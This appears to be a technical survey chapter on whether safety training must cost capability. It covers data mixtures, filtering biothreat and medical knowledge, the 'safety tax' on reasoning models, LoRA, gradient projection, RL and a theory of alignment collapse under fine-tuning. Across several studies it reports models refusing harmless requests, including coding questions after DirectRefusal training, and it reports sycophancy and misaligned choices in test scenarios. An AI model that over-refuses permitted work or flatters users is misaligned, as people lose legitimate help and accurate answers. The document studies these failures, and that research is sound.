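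If the warm rewrites do no worse than the neutral ones, within a margin set in advance, Shi and colleagues are right that the loss of accuracy came from the data and the training. A clear gap would support the first team's claim that warm training causes errors. Even with a clear gap, the loss would be a training artifact if the sixth version were as warm as the warm rewrites and as accurate as the neutral ones.

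## Varying the data mixture

In the proposed warmth experiment, every version of the training data contains the same conversations in the same quantity. A developer who adds safety data to a training run usually changes the quantities too. If the run stays the same length, the safety data replaces other data. A drop in reasoning could then come from the loss of reasoning data (displacement) or from what the model learns from the safety data (interference).

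Three runs can separate the two. The scores here are invented:

| Run | Capability data | Other data | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 units | None | 70 |
| Filler | 80 units | 20 units of neutral text | 66 |
| Safety | 80 units | 20 units of safety data | 65 |

In the filler run, filler replaced 20 units of capability data and the capability score fell 4 points. That drop is displacement, because it came from losing capability data. The safety run was identical except that it used safety data instead of filler, and its score fell 5 points, so the extra point is interference from the content of the safety data.

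The split between displacement and interference depends on the filler. If the neutral text taught enough reasoning to raise the score by a point, a model trained with inert filler would have scored 65, and all five lost points would be displacement. Good filler differs from the safety data only in subject, such as conversations of the same length and layout about cooking or travel. Running two different fillers shows how much the choice affects the result. The one point of interference could also be noise, since reliably detecting a gap that small could take nearly 8,000 paired questions.

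### Replacing data and adding it

The three runs replace capability data with other data. In an addition design, the developer keeps all 100 units of capability data and adds 20 units of other data. The model then sees as much capability data as before, although capability data falls to 83% of the total.

The right comparison for a run with added data is a run with the same amount of added neutral filler, because the longer training can hide a loss. Suppose the model scores 70 both in the original run and with 20 extra units of safety data. If 20 extra units of filler would have raised the score to 71, the safety content lowered the score by one point relative to filler.

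The runs being compared should match in total tokens, number of updates and learning rate. Counting examples instead of tokens can mislead, because a fifth of the examples may contain much less than a fifth of the text. The learning rate usually falls during training, so making a run longer also changes how strongly the model learns from each batch. Two runs of equal length that add data to the original mixture therefore share a learning rate schedule with each other, but not with the original run.

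Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used an addition design to study toxic text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, raising the toxic share from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. Moderate amounts of toxic text improved scores on MMLU. No clean text was removed, so its loss could not have affected the scores. However, total training grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so some of the gain may have come from training on more text. Training comparison models with the same amount of extra clean text would show how much of the gain came from the added volume.

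The toxic data made the models' writing more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to correct. When the team adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, models that had seen some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained only on clean text. A developer who compared the data mixtures before this correction would have chosen the clean one, even though it led to more toxic models afterward.

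### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

A later training stage can cause displacement even if nobody removes any data, because the model then trains only on the new stage's data. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning at first gave the model no practice at predicting ordinary text, until Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining updates.

The mixed model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The team also tried leaving out the pretraining text and using a stronger KL penalty to limit how far the model moved, but this worked less well than mixing the text in.

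That result is consistent with displacement but doesn't measure it. Mixing in a different body of ordinary text would show whether the original data was necessary or any practice at general prediction would have been enough. The remedy took little compute by the standards of the time. Training the largest model on mixed data took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Adding alignment documents to pretraining

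*Alignment Pretraining*, discussed earlier for its small alignment tax, tested both replacement and addition on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action, it chose the misaligned one 45% of the time.

In the replacement run, a filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, mostly discussion of AI, and the team repeated other documents from the same collection to fill the gap. Misaligned choices fell to 31%. In the addition run, the team kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems choose the aligned action in high-stakes situations. Misaligned choices fell to 9%, and to 6% on scenarios from sources that the synthetic documents didn't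 cover.

The team then gave every model the same SFT and preference training and tested its capabilities. These are four of the seven tests and the average of all seven, in percent:

| Model | MMLU | Science questions (ARC-Easy) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 48 |
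| Aligned documents throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

When the documents appeared throughout training, the average dropped 4 points. Displacement is an unlikely cause, since the documents didn't replace any other data. Interference may have caused the drop, but it could also be chance, because adding the documents reshuffled the other data and the team could train only one seed per model.

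Which benchmarks dropped most depended on when the synthetic documents were added. The model that saw them throughout training scored 11 points lower on ARC-Easy, and the model that saw them late scored 6 points lower on MMLU. On each of the seven tests, at least one of the three treated models came within 3 points of the baseline, though no single model did so on every test. The losses therefore look more like an artifact of the training recipe than an unavoidable effect of alignment. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the full version and lost half as many points on average. After all training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the full version.

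The study had no run with neutral synthetic documents, but it included a model trained on the same quantity of documents in which the AI chooses the *misaligned* action, written by the same generators about the same scenarios. Comparing that model's capability scores with the aligned model's would show whether the aligned content affected capability or whether any synthetic text of this type has the same effect.

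### Filtering a subject out of the data

Developers also remove data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. This can weaken the model in related subjects that the removed text supported, so those are the subjects to test.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained the filtered models on the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline by repeating a little of the remaining text. The simplest filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of pretraining documents. In one version, the team replaced the text removed from the final training stage with documents that contained blocklisted terms but that a classifier had judged harmless. This kept the amount of scientific text similar and matched the removed material more closely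 than random web pages would have. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. One method dropped whole documents, while the other dropped only the medical words and phrases, either by excluding them from the training loss or by also hiding them from the model.

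In one experiment, researchers trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the amount filtered from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering individual tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents. Part of the biology loss from document filtering was therefore an artifact of removing useful biology text along with the medical text.

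Token filtering and document filtering both brought the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, down to about chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. It also suppressed medical knowledge far more thoroughly than document filtering did. The model that never saw the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

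The remaining biology loss may be unavoidable in any model that knows no medicine, or it may come from mistakes by the classifier that labelled the tokens. A better classifier would help to tell which. Medicine and biology are also easier to separate than some other pairs of subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open questions whether filtering can work for closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems, and whether filtering one subject can substantially change a model's abilities in another.

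Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering out toxic text, by contrast, had made a model harder to control on toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, whereas recognising toxicity means judging familiar words in context.

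### Fitting scores over many mixtures

Three runs describe one change to the mixture. To see the whole range, an investigator can train models on many mixtures and fit a formula to the results. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found one that works well for validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text. For text from domain *i*, such as code or books, the loss is

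*L*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ exp(Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ).

Here *r*ⱼ is the share of training data from domain *j*, *c*ᵢ is the loss that no mixture of these domains removes, and *k*ᵢ, which is normally positive, sets the scale. The cross-term *t*ᵢⱼ describes how training on domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*, and a lower value means that domain *j* helps more.

Ye and colleagues read a negative cross-term as a sign that one domain helps another. But the shares always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every *t*ᵢⱼ only multiplies the exponential by a constant, which a smaller *k*ᵢ can cancel. The data therefore determine only the differences between cross-terms. Moving a share δ of the mixture from domain *a* to domain *b* multiplies the removable part of the loss by

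exp[δ(*t*ᵢ_b − *t*ᵢ_a)].

Suppose that, for reasoning text, the cross-term is −1 for capability data, 0 for neutral filler and 0.25 for safety data. Replacing 20% of the capability data with filler multiplies the removable loss by exp(0.20), or 1.22, while replacing the same share with safety data multiplies it by exp(0.25), or 1.28. The difference between the safety and filler terms measures interference. Without a neutral source in the mixtures, the formula can't separate interference from displacement.

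Ye and colleagues studied five broad domains and found that most had little effect on one another. Dialogue helped with internet text, while code and mathematics raised the loss on prose. This means that code and mathematics helped prose less than the data they replaced did. It doesn't show that adding them to an unchanged supply of prose would do harm.

With *M* sources, the formula has *M* + 2 coefficients for each loss, but the data can determine only *M* + 1 of them. Fitting it to three sources therefore takes at least four runs, and testing the predictions takes more. Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and tested it on eight more. The average error was about 0.04 for code and less than 0.01 for books and web text. Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest losses gave average errors of 0.88 for code, 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web text.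 *Aioli* (2024) checked the same form in six other data settings, where it explained 99.1% of the variation in loss on average.

An investigator can fit a curve for each trait, find a mixture that should meet both targets, and train a model on it. Ye and colleagues did something similar with a 70-million-parameter model already trained on the Pile, a general text collection. They continued its training on four mixtures of the Pile and Python code, then used the fitted curves to find the share of Python at which the loss on general text would not change. A model trained at that share improved at Python and performed about as well on the Pile as before. A larger share would have made it avoidably worse on the Pile.

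These formulas predict loss on text, which may not closely track traits such as mathematical accuracy or honesty. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds a second formula to predict benchmark accuracy from loss. An investigator who instead fits a formula directly to refusal rates or honesty scores should test it on mixtures left out of the fit before relying on it.

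### What no mixture of the existing data contains

A sweep over mixtures covers only the sources that the investigator already has. If every warm response in the data agrees with the user's mistakes and every correction is cold, no mixture will contain a warm correction. Someone has to write one, as with the rewritten responses that resolved conflicts between preference labels.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out nearly all discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices only from 45% to 31%. A developer who varied only the amount of that discussion might have concluded that about 31% was the limit. Adding new documents without any filtering lowered the rate to 9%. A formula fitted to runs without those documents would not have predicted this, because it would have no cross-term for them.

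How the investigator divides the data also limits the search. Rathi and Radford got better results for biology by separating medical and biological text within the same document. In their tests, no selection of whole documents did as well at the same level of medical knowledge.

### Why small runs can choose the wrong mixture

Most developers can't afford to try dozens of mixtures at full scale, so they compare mixtures using small models or short runs and use the best one for the full run. Ye and colleagues warn that the ranking of mixtures can change with model size and training length. Their method uses smaller runs to predict each mixture's full-scale loss before fitting the formula to those predictions and choosing a mixture.

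*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives a formula that predicts loss from model size, number of training tokens and mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes two ways to combine these variables. In the additive version, the mixture changes only the lowest loss that a model can approach, so the best mixture is the same at every size. In the joint version, mixture and scale interact, so the best mixture can change. The joint version may be more accurate, but it needs more training runs to fit.

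Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a reason for the interaction. In their theory, domains share basic skills, but their specialised skills compete for the model's limited capacity. In a simplified case, two domains share no skills, and the loss on each is inversely proportional to the capacity devoted to it. Training then divides capacity in proportion to the square roots of the domains' shares of the data. With an even mixture, each domain gets half the capacity. If one domain's share of the data falls to 20%, it gets a third of the capacity, and its loss rises by half. A model with twice the capacity, trained on that uneven mixture, would have a lower loss on both domains than the original model trained on the even mixture.

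In an addition design, which keeps all the original data, competition for capacity can also cause a loss. Neutral filler takes up capacity too, so it should be about as hard to learn as the safety data. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a shortage of capacity for interference.

Repetition causes a more practical problem, because a small, high-quality dataset may appear once in a short trial and many times in the full run. For example, a dataset of 120 million tokens that makes up 30% of the mixture appears once in a run of 400 million tokens and 16 times in a run of 6.4 billion. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that about four passes through a dataset are as useful as new data, after which the benefit declines.

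Zhou and colleagues mixed a small set of good Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text and looked for the mixture that best predicted new Wikipedia text. They tried to find it from runs about 1/16 as long as the full one. In one version they kept the whole Wikipedia set, and in the other they cut both sources to 1/16 of their size, so that each article appeared as often as it would in the full run. The table shows how far the predicted share of web text was from the best share:

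| Model size | Error with the whole Wikipedia set | Error with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.85 is close to the worst possible, since shares run from 0 to 1. The short trials greatly overestimated how much Wikipedia text to use because it had not yet become repetitive. Matching the repetition corrected most of this error, except in the smallest model, where it made the prediction worse. Extrapolating from trials of four different lengths also worked without matching the repetition, but those trials together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

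Safety datasets are often small too, so the same error could affect a test for a trade-off. A 30% share of safety data might preserve reasoning in a short trial but harm it in the full run, because the full run goes through the same examples 16 times. An investigator can reduce this risk by shrinking every data source in proportion to the length of the trial, then training a few of the most promising mixtures at full length.

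## Varying the training method: the dispute over safety and reasoning

The mixture experiments vary the training data and keep the training method fixed. But the same safety data can reduce a model's reasoning ability by different amounts depending on which weights the training changes, whose words the model imitates, and whether it imitates examples at all. Researchers have tested how each factor affects the well-known drop in reasoning that often follows safety training.

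Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They studied three large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Other groups had built these 32-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning the same Qwen model on worked solutions. That training had made them better at reasoning but less safe. One, s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, compared with 16.7% for the Qwen model.

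To restore safety, Huang and colleagues used SFT on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times and updating every weight. They compared two datasets. Each DirectRefusal example pairs a harmful request with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain examples contain long chains of thought that vary with the request. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

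| Model | AIME'24 | Science (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The team concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. It tied this conclusion to its own pipeline, in which safety training follows reasoning training, and warned that reinforcement learning might give different results.

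### Signs of an artifact in the original results

The two datasets reached different levels of safety, so their losses of 7 and 31 points are not directly comparable. A fairer baseline is to choose between s1.1-32B and its DirectRefusal version at random, with equal odds, which would produce harmful answers 30.6% of the time and average 47.9% on reasoning. The SafeChain model is about as safe and scores 56.3% on reasoning. Even in the first study, then, the amount of reasoning performance lost at a given level of safety depended on the data.

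After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B's score on GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model didn't become safer, a gain in safety can't explain the lower score. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because GPQA has only 198 questions.

The DirectRefusal model scored below the original Qwen model on all three reasoning tests, so it lost more than reasoning training had added. Its training data contained no harmless questions, and every example used the same very short thought. The model may have learned to stop thinking, or to refuse whatever it was asked. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed that models fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal often refused programming questions. Some coding tests hide this by starting the answer for the model, which pushes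 it to write code. They suspect this is why the SafeChain paper reported improved scores on some tests after safety training.

Huang and colleagues did not run a control for these habits. One possible control would train the model on 1,000 harmless questions, each with the same kind of short fixed thought and a correct answer. If reasoning declined just as much, the cause would be the format of the examples rather than their safety content.

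### Changing fewer directions in the weights

LoRA, one of the methods in the earlier comparison of safety training at unequal gains, freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns an addition to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*.

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so the change can have at most *r* independent directions. The constant α scales the change.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how many directions ordinary fine-tuning changes. They used the stable rank, which is 1 if the whole change lies in one direction and *n* if it spreads evenly over *n* directions. After full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, the stable rank was about 40 to 100 in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Earlier research had traced refusal to one or a few directions, so most of the change might be unnecessary for safety and harmful to reasoning.

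They tested this on three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Using the same DirectRefusal data, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at *r* = 1, the smallest possible rank. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models, with small losses in some cases, such as programming for the largest model. Changing only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as changing all of them.

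This comparison handles unequal safety better than most. Xue and Mirzasoleiman scored both methods after every pass through the data, so readers can compare models at similar safety levels, not just at the end of training. But both safety tests used plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and no harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

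A simplified mathematical model predicts when LoRA should work. It has a linear predictor that already performs one task and then learns another, and it assumes that the two tasks use separate directions. If full fine-tuning runs to completion, the predictor forgets the first task entirely. With LoRA, the error on the first task is at most about

*C* × (*r* − *r*_new) / *d*,

where *C* is the error from always predicting zero, *r*_new is the rank that the new task needs, and *d* is the stable rank of the weights for the old task. If *r* is one higher than necessary, the limit is under 1% of *C* when *d* is 118.5, but 83% when *d* is 1.2. A skill that depends on many directions can spare one.

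Under this theory, LoRA protects reasoning because reasoning uses many directions, so it should protect simpler skills less well. LoRA failed to give a good trade-off for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman take this as support for the theory, arguing that following instructions is probably a simpler skill. But they did not measure how many directions it uses, and this model was also much smaller than the other three.

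### Rewriting the safety examples in the model's own words

The safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so SFT teaches the model unfamiliar wording along with refusals. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that this distribution shift causes the loss in reasoning ability. Tiansheng Huang also led the original study.

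Their remedy is to have the model under training rewrite the thought and the answer in each example. A filter restores the original text if the rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. They then fine-tuned s1.1-7B on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets with the same settings:

| Safety data | Version | Reasoning, average of four tests | Safe answers, average of three tests | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
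|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal | Original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| | Rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | Original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| | Rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT | Original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| | Rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison because its two versions produced almost identical results on every safety test. Rewriting the data recovered 21.2 of the 36.7 points lost on reasoning, or 58%. It recovered 77% with DirectRefusal, though the model was slightly less safe, and only 20% with STAR-1. All three models trained on rewritten data still scored 9 to 16 points below the starting model on reasoning.

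The benefit grew with the amount of rewriting. In a set of 600 DirectRefusal examples, raising the rewritten share from none to all increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. In a related experiment with only original examples, accuracy fell to 16.4% as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600. Both experiments appear to include a run on 600 original examples, yet the reported accuracies are 29.0% and 16.4%, so results may vary a good deal between runs. Such variation would still be hard pressed to explain a gain of 37 points.

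Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces a single fixed thought with hundreds of different ones. The improvement could come from this variety, from longer thoughts, or from familiar wording. An investigator could test the role of familiarity by having a different model rewrite the same examples under the same instructions. If its versions protected reasoning equally well, familiarity would not explain the improvement.

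The original recipe may also have used far more training than it needed. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples cut harmful answers on BeaverTails from 55.1% to 5.7%, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest's harmless requests, which only sound dangerous, the share the model did not refuse fell from 100% to 51.8%, about the same as after 1,000 examples. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, kept that share at 81.2%. Training on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, lowered it to 43.8%.

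Xie and colleagues also combined rewriting with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision. The table gives average reasoning and safety scores for s1.1-7B after DirectRefusal training:

| Method | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Reasoning 18.5, safety 99.5 | Reasoning 48.7, safety 96.3 |
| QLoRA | Reasoning 58.0, safety 38.3 | Reasoning 59.2, safety 98.7 |

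The QLoRA model trained on the original examples kept its reasoning but gained no safety, so it is no evidence that LoRA avoids the tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had made models safe with LoRA and the same dataset, but at five times the learning rate. Five of the QLoRA model's eight scores match the starting model's exactly, including its score on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, so the run may hardly have changed the model. Oddly, the same settings worked very well with the rewritten examples.

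### Removing conflicting gradients

Two objectives conflict locally when a small step that lowers the loss on one raises the loss on the other. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes this effect from each safety update. Let *g* be the gradient of the safety loss, and let the columns of *U* be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the gradients of the general tasks to be protected. The method replaces *g* with

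*g*′ = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*).

Take a network with two weights, where the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the reasoning gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Training moves against the gradient. A step of size η along −*g* lowers the safety loss by η but raises the reasoning loss by 0.6η. The overlap between the two gradients is −0.6, so

*g*′ = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).

The direction −*g*′ is at right angles to the reasoning gradient, so a small step along it lowers the safety loss by 0.64η and leaves the reasoning loss unchanged. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients conflict but are not exactly opposite.

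The formula removes overlap whether it helps or hurts. If the reasoning gradient were (0.6, 0.8), an ordinary safety step would improve both traits, and projection would discard the improvement in reasoning. The guarantee also holds only for very small steps, because the gradients change direction as the weights change. The method therefore recalculates the protected directions every few updates.

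The strongest test trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for safety with SFT and then DPO. Higher is better on every measure:

| Training | WildChat (safety) | StrongREJECT (safety) | IFEval | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 |
| SFT then DPO | 65.8 | 95.5 | 51.9 | 31.0 | 72.1 |
| With LoRA | 69.9 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 21.0 | 64.8 |
| With projection | 63.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 31.3 | 70.6 |

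The plain and projected models score within about 2 points of each other on both safety tests. Projection preserved almost all of the ability to follow instructions, so most of the loss under plain training was avoidable. It did little for GPQA, the closest of these tests to a reasoning test, and MMLU fell further with projection than without it. This may be because the protected gradients came from data on helpfulness and truthfulness. In a separate comparison, protecting only helpfulness did much less for factual recall than protecting truthfulness. Gradients from reasoning problems might protect reasoning, but these experiments used ordinary instruction-tuned models, so they don't test the safety tax on reasoning models.

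LoRA harmed reasoning far more than full fine-tuning did here, though the resulting model was slightly safer. LoRA's success with DeepSeek's distilled models therefore doesn't carry over to every model and training method.

### Rewarding correct answers instead of imitating them

SFT and RL can produce equally accurate models that have moved very different distances from where they started. Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time. It could become always right by dropping its wrong answers and keeping its correct ones in the same proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model would then be ln 2, or about 0.7. If it instead learned to always reproduce one solution from another model that it originally had a one-in-a-million chance of writing, the divergence would be ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. RL with a KL penalty favours the smaller change. SFT pulls the model towards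 whatever solution is in the data, and a larger change gives it more opportunity to forget other things.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied RL with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of answers to mathematics and programming problems. They trained models to reason and measured the effect on safety, whereas Huang and colleagues had trained for safety and measured the effect on reasoning. Cho and Song's results can show that reasoning training need not make a model less safe, but not that a developer can make an unsafe reasoning model safe without weakening its reasoning.

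Across several Qwen models, harmfulness, scored from 0 to 4, changed by an average of −0.02 after RL (95% confidence interval −0.04 to about +0.01). For two models trained with SFT, the score rose by 0.83. The share of harmful answers fell by 3 points after RL and rose by 25 after SFT.

The average hides a rise in harmful answers from the RL model most comparable to the SFT models, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. RL training raised its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of nearly four standard errors. This was still less damage than SFT did, as the two SFT models reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Falls in harmful answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had started at 62.6%, helped to offset the RL model's rise in the average.

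The reasoning gains were also unequal. Other groups had trained the SFT models, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, on their own data, and s1.1 had gained more than 22 points in tests by Huang and colleagues. Cho and colleagues describe the reasoning of their own RL models as maintained or modestly improved. A fair test would train one copy of a model with SFT and another with RL, on the same problems, until their reasoning scores matched.

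Their theory gives a condition under which RL leaves safety alone. It treats each answer as following one of several reasoning paths, where path *i* has a probability *g*ᵢ of success and *s*ᵢ of being safe. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each path by *w*ᵢ = exp(*g*ᵢ/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average change in safety is at most

|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*],

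with the averages taken over the starting model's paths. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

The guarantee is weak without independence. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound, but their KL penalties were so small (β of 0.001 or less) that an ideal model would put nearly all its probability on successful paths. If those paths made up half the starting model's probability, the bound would be 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which permits any change. The theory also treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for mathematics and harmful requests, so a small KL divergence on mathematics problems does not guarantee a small change elsewhere.

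### Changing the data and the objective separately

Rewriting examples changes the data, while switching from SFT to RL changes both the data and the objective. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) varied the data and the objective separately while searching for ways to reduce sycophancy in the small model Qwen3.5-2B. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and saw its score, then repeated the process for at least 150 methods in each condition.

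The score is the geometric mean of results from several sycophancy tests. Each result is the share of the gap between the starting model and a perfect result that the new model closes. A method failed if any of three capability scores dropped significantly.

| What the agents could change | Best score |
|---|---|
| SFT only, with unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| SFT only, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
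| SFT plus KL self-distillation, with any data they could build | 18.7% |
| Any training method | 26.4% |

All four conditions banned benchmark data and the outputs of stronger models. In KL self-distillation, the model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. For example, the copy might receive a question without pressure from the user, while the model in training receives the same question with it. Matching whole probability distributions gives the model more information than imitating one written answer and discourages drift.

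Freedom to vary the data did not help SFT, but adding this one mechanism closed about two-thirds of the gap to the unrestricted search. Most of the unrestricted methods also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The best one steered the frozen copy to be less sycophantic, then trained the model to match it.

The geometric mean exaggerates the contrast, because a low score on one test pulls the whole score down. On a test of feedback to users, SFT with free data closed 37% of the gap and the KL version 62%. On a test based on personal disputes, the figures were 1% and 13%. Each condition was also searched only once, and each result is the best of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues present the ablation as a case study of one failure in one model. It shows that a long search over data can miss a much better trade-off that a different objective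 makes available. Data can still matter a lot for reasoning models, where rewriting the examples made a large difference with the objective unchanged.

### The theory that fine-tuning must erode safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the damage is built into the way gradient descent works. Like Cho and colleagues, they consider a safe model that learns something else. They prove that safety degrades if three conditions hold:

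1. Safety is sensitive to changes in only a few weight directions, where the loss curves sharply.
2. The first updates for the new task are nearly at right angles to those directions.
3. The curvature of the new task's loss bends later updates towards them.

The third condition works like a sideways force on a moving object. At first the weights have no speed in the sensitive direction, but they accelerate. With a constant acceleration γ, they drift ½γ*t*² by time *t*. If the safety loss has curvature λ in that direction, it rises by

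½λ(½γ*t*²)² = λγ²*t*⁴/8.

Doubling the training multiplies the damage by sixteen, so a model can seem unaffected for a while and then deteriorate quickly. Springer and colleagues conclude that alignment fragility is "an intrinsic geometric property" and that defences that check only the initial direction are insufficient.

The first condition is plausible for refusals because a rank-1 update can teach them. The third has to be tested for each task. If γ is zero, the formula predicts no damage, and if it is small, the damage may be inevitable but too slight to notice. The *t*⁴ law applies only early in training.

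The simplest version of the proof assumes that the starting model is already optimal for safety, so any change that affects safety must reduce it. Springer and colleagues say that weaker local conditions are enough. But many real models are far from optimal, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B became safer in some of Cho and colleagues' RL runs.

More importantly, the theorem covers only models trained by gradient descent on the new task's loss alone. If the developer adds safety examples, a KL penalty or a correction to each gradient, the weights take a different path. The proof therefore applies to one family of training methods and cannot establish an intrinsic trade-off. It also does not transfer easily to the original safety tax, because reasoning would then have to be the trait that depends on a few sensitive directions, while the LoRA theory explains its results by assuming that reasoning depends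 on many.

The warning about moving gradients has support. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested a version of its projection that never recalculated the protected directions. After DPO, the model trained this way scored 1.50 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, about the same as the 1.57 without projection. Recalculating every five steps raised the score to 3.35, slightly above the starting model's 3.33.

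### What remains of "unavoidable"

The remedies differ in how well they match safety, and only two of the studies tested a remedy for safety training on reasoning models:

| Remedy | Compared at equal safety? | Reasoning that was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Roughly, by scoring every pass through the data | Little or none |
| Rewritten examples | Yes for R1-ACT; nearly for the other two datasets | 9 to 16 points with full fine-tuning |
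| Rewritten examples with QLoRA | Close to the fully fine-tuned models | None on average |
| Gradient projection | Nearly, in SFT followed by DPO | Not tested on reasoning models |
| Verifiable rewards | No, and the reasoning gains were unequal too | Not tested after safety training |

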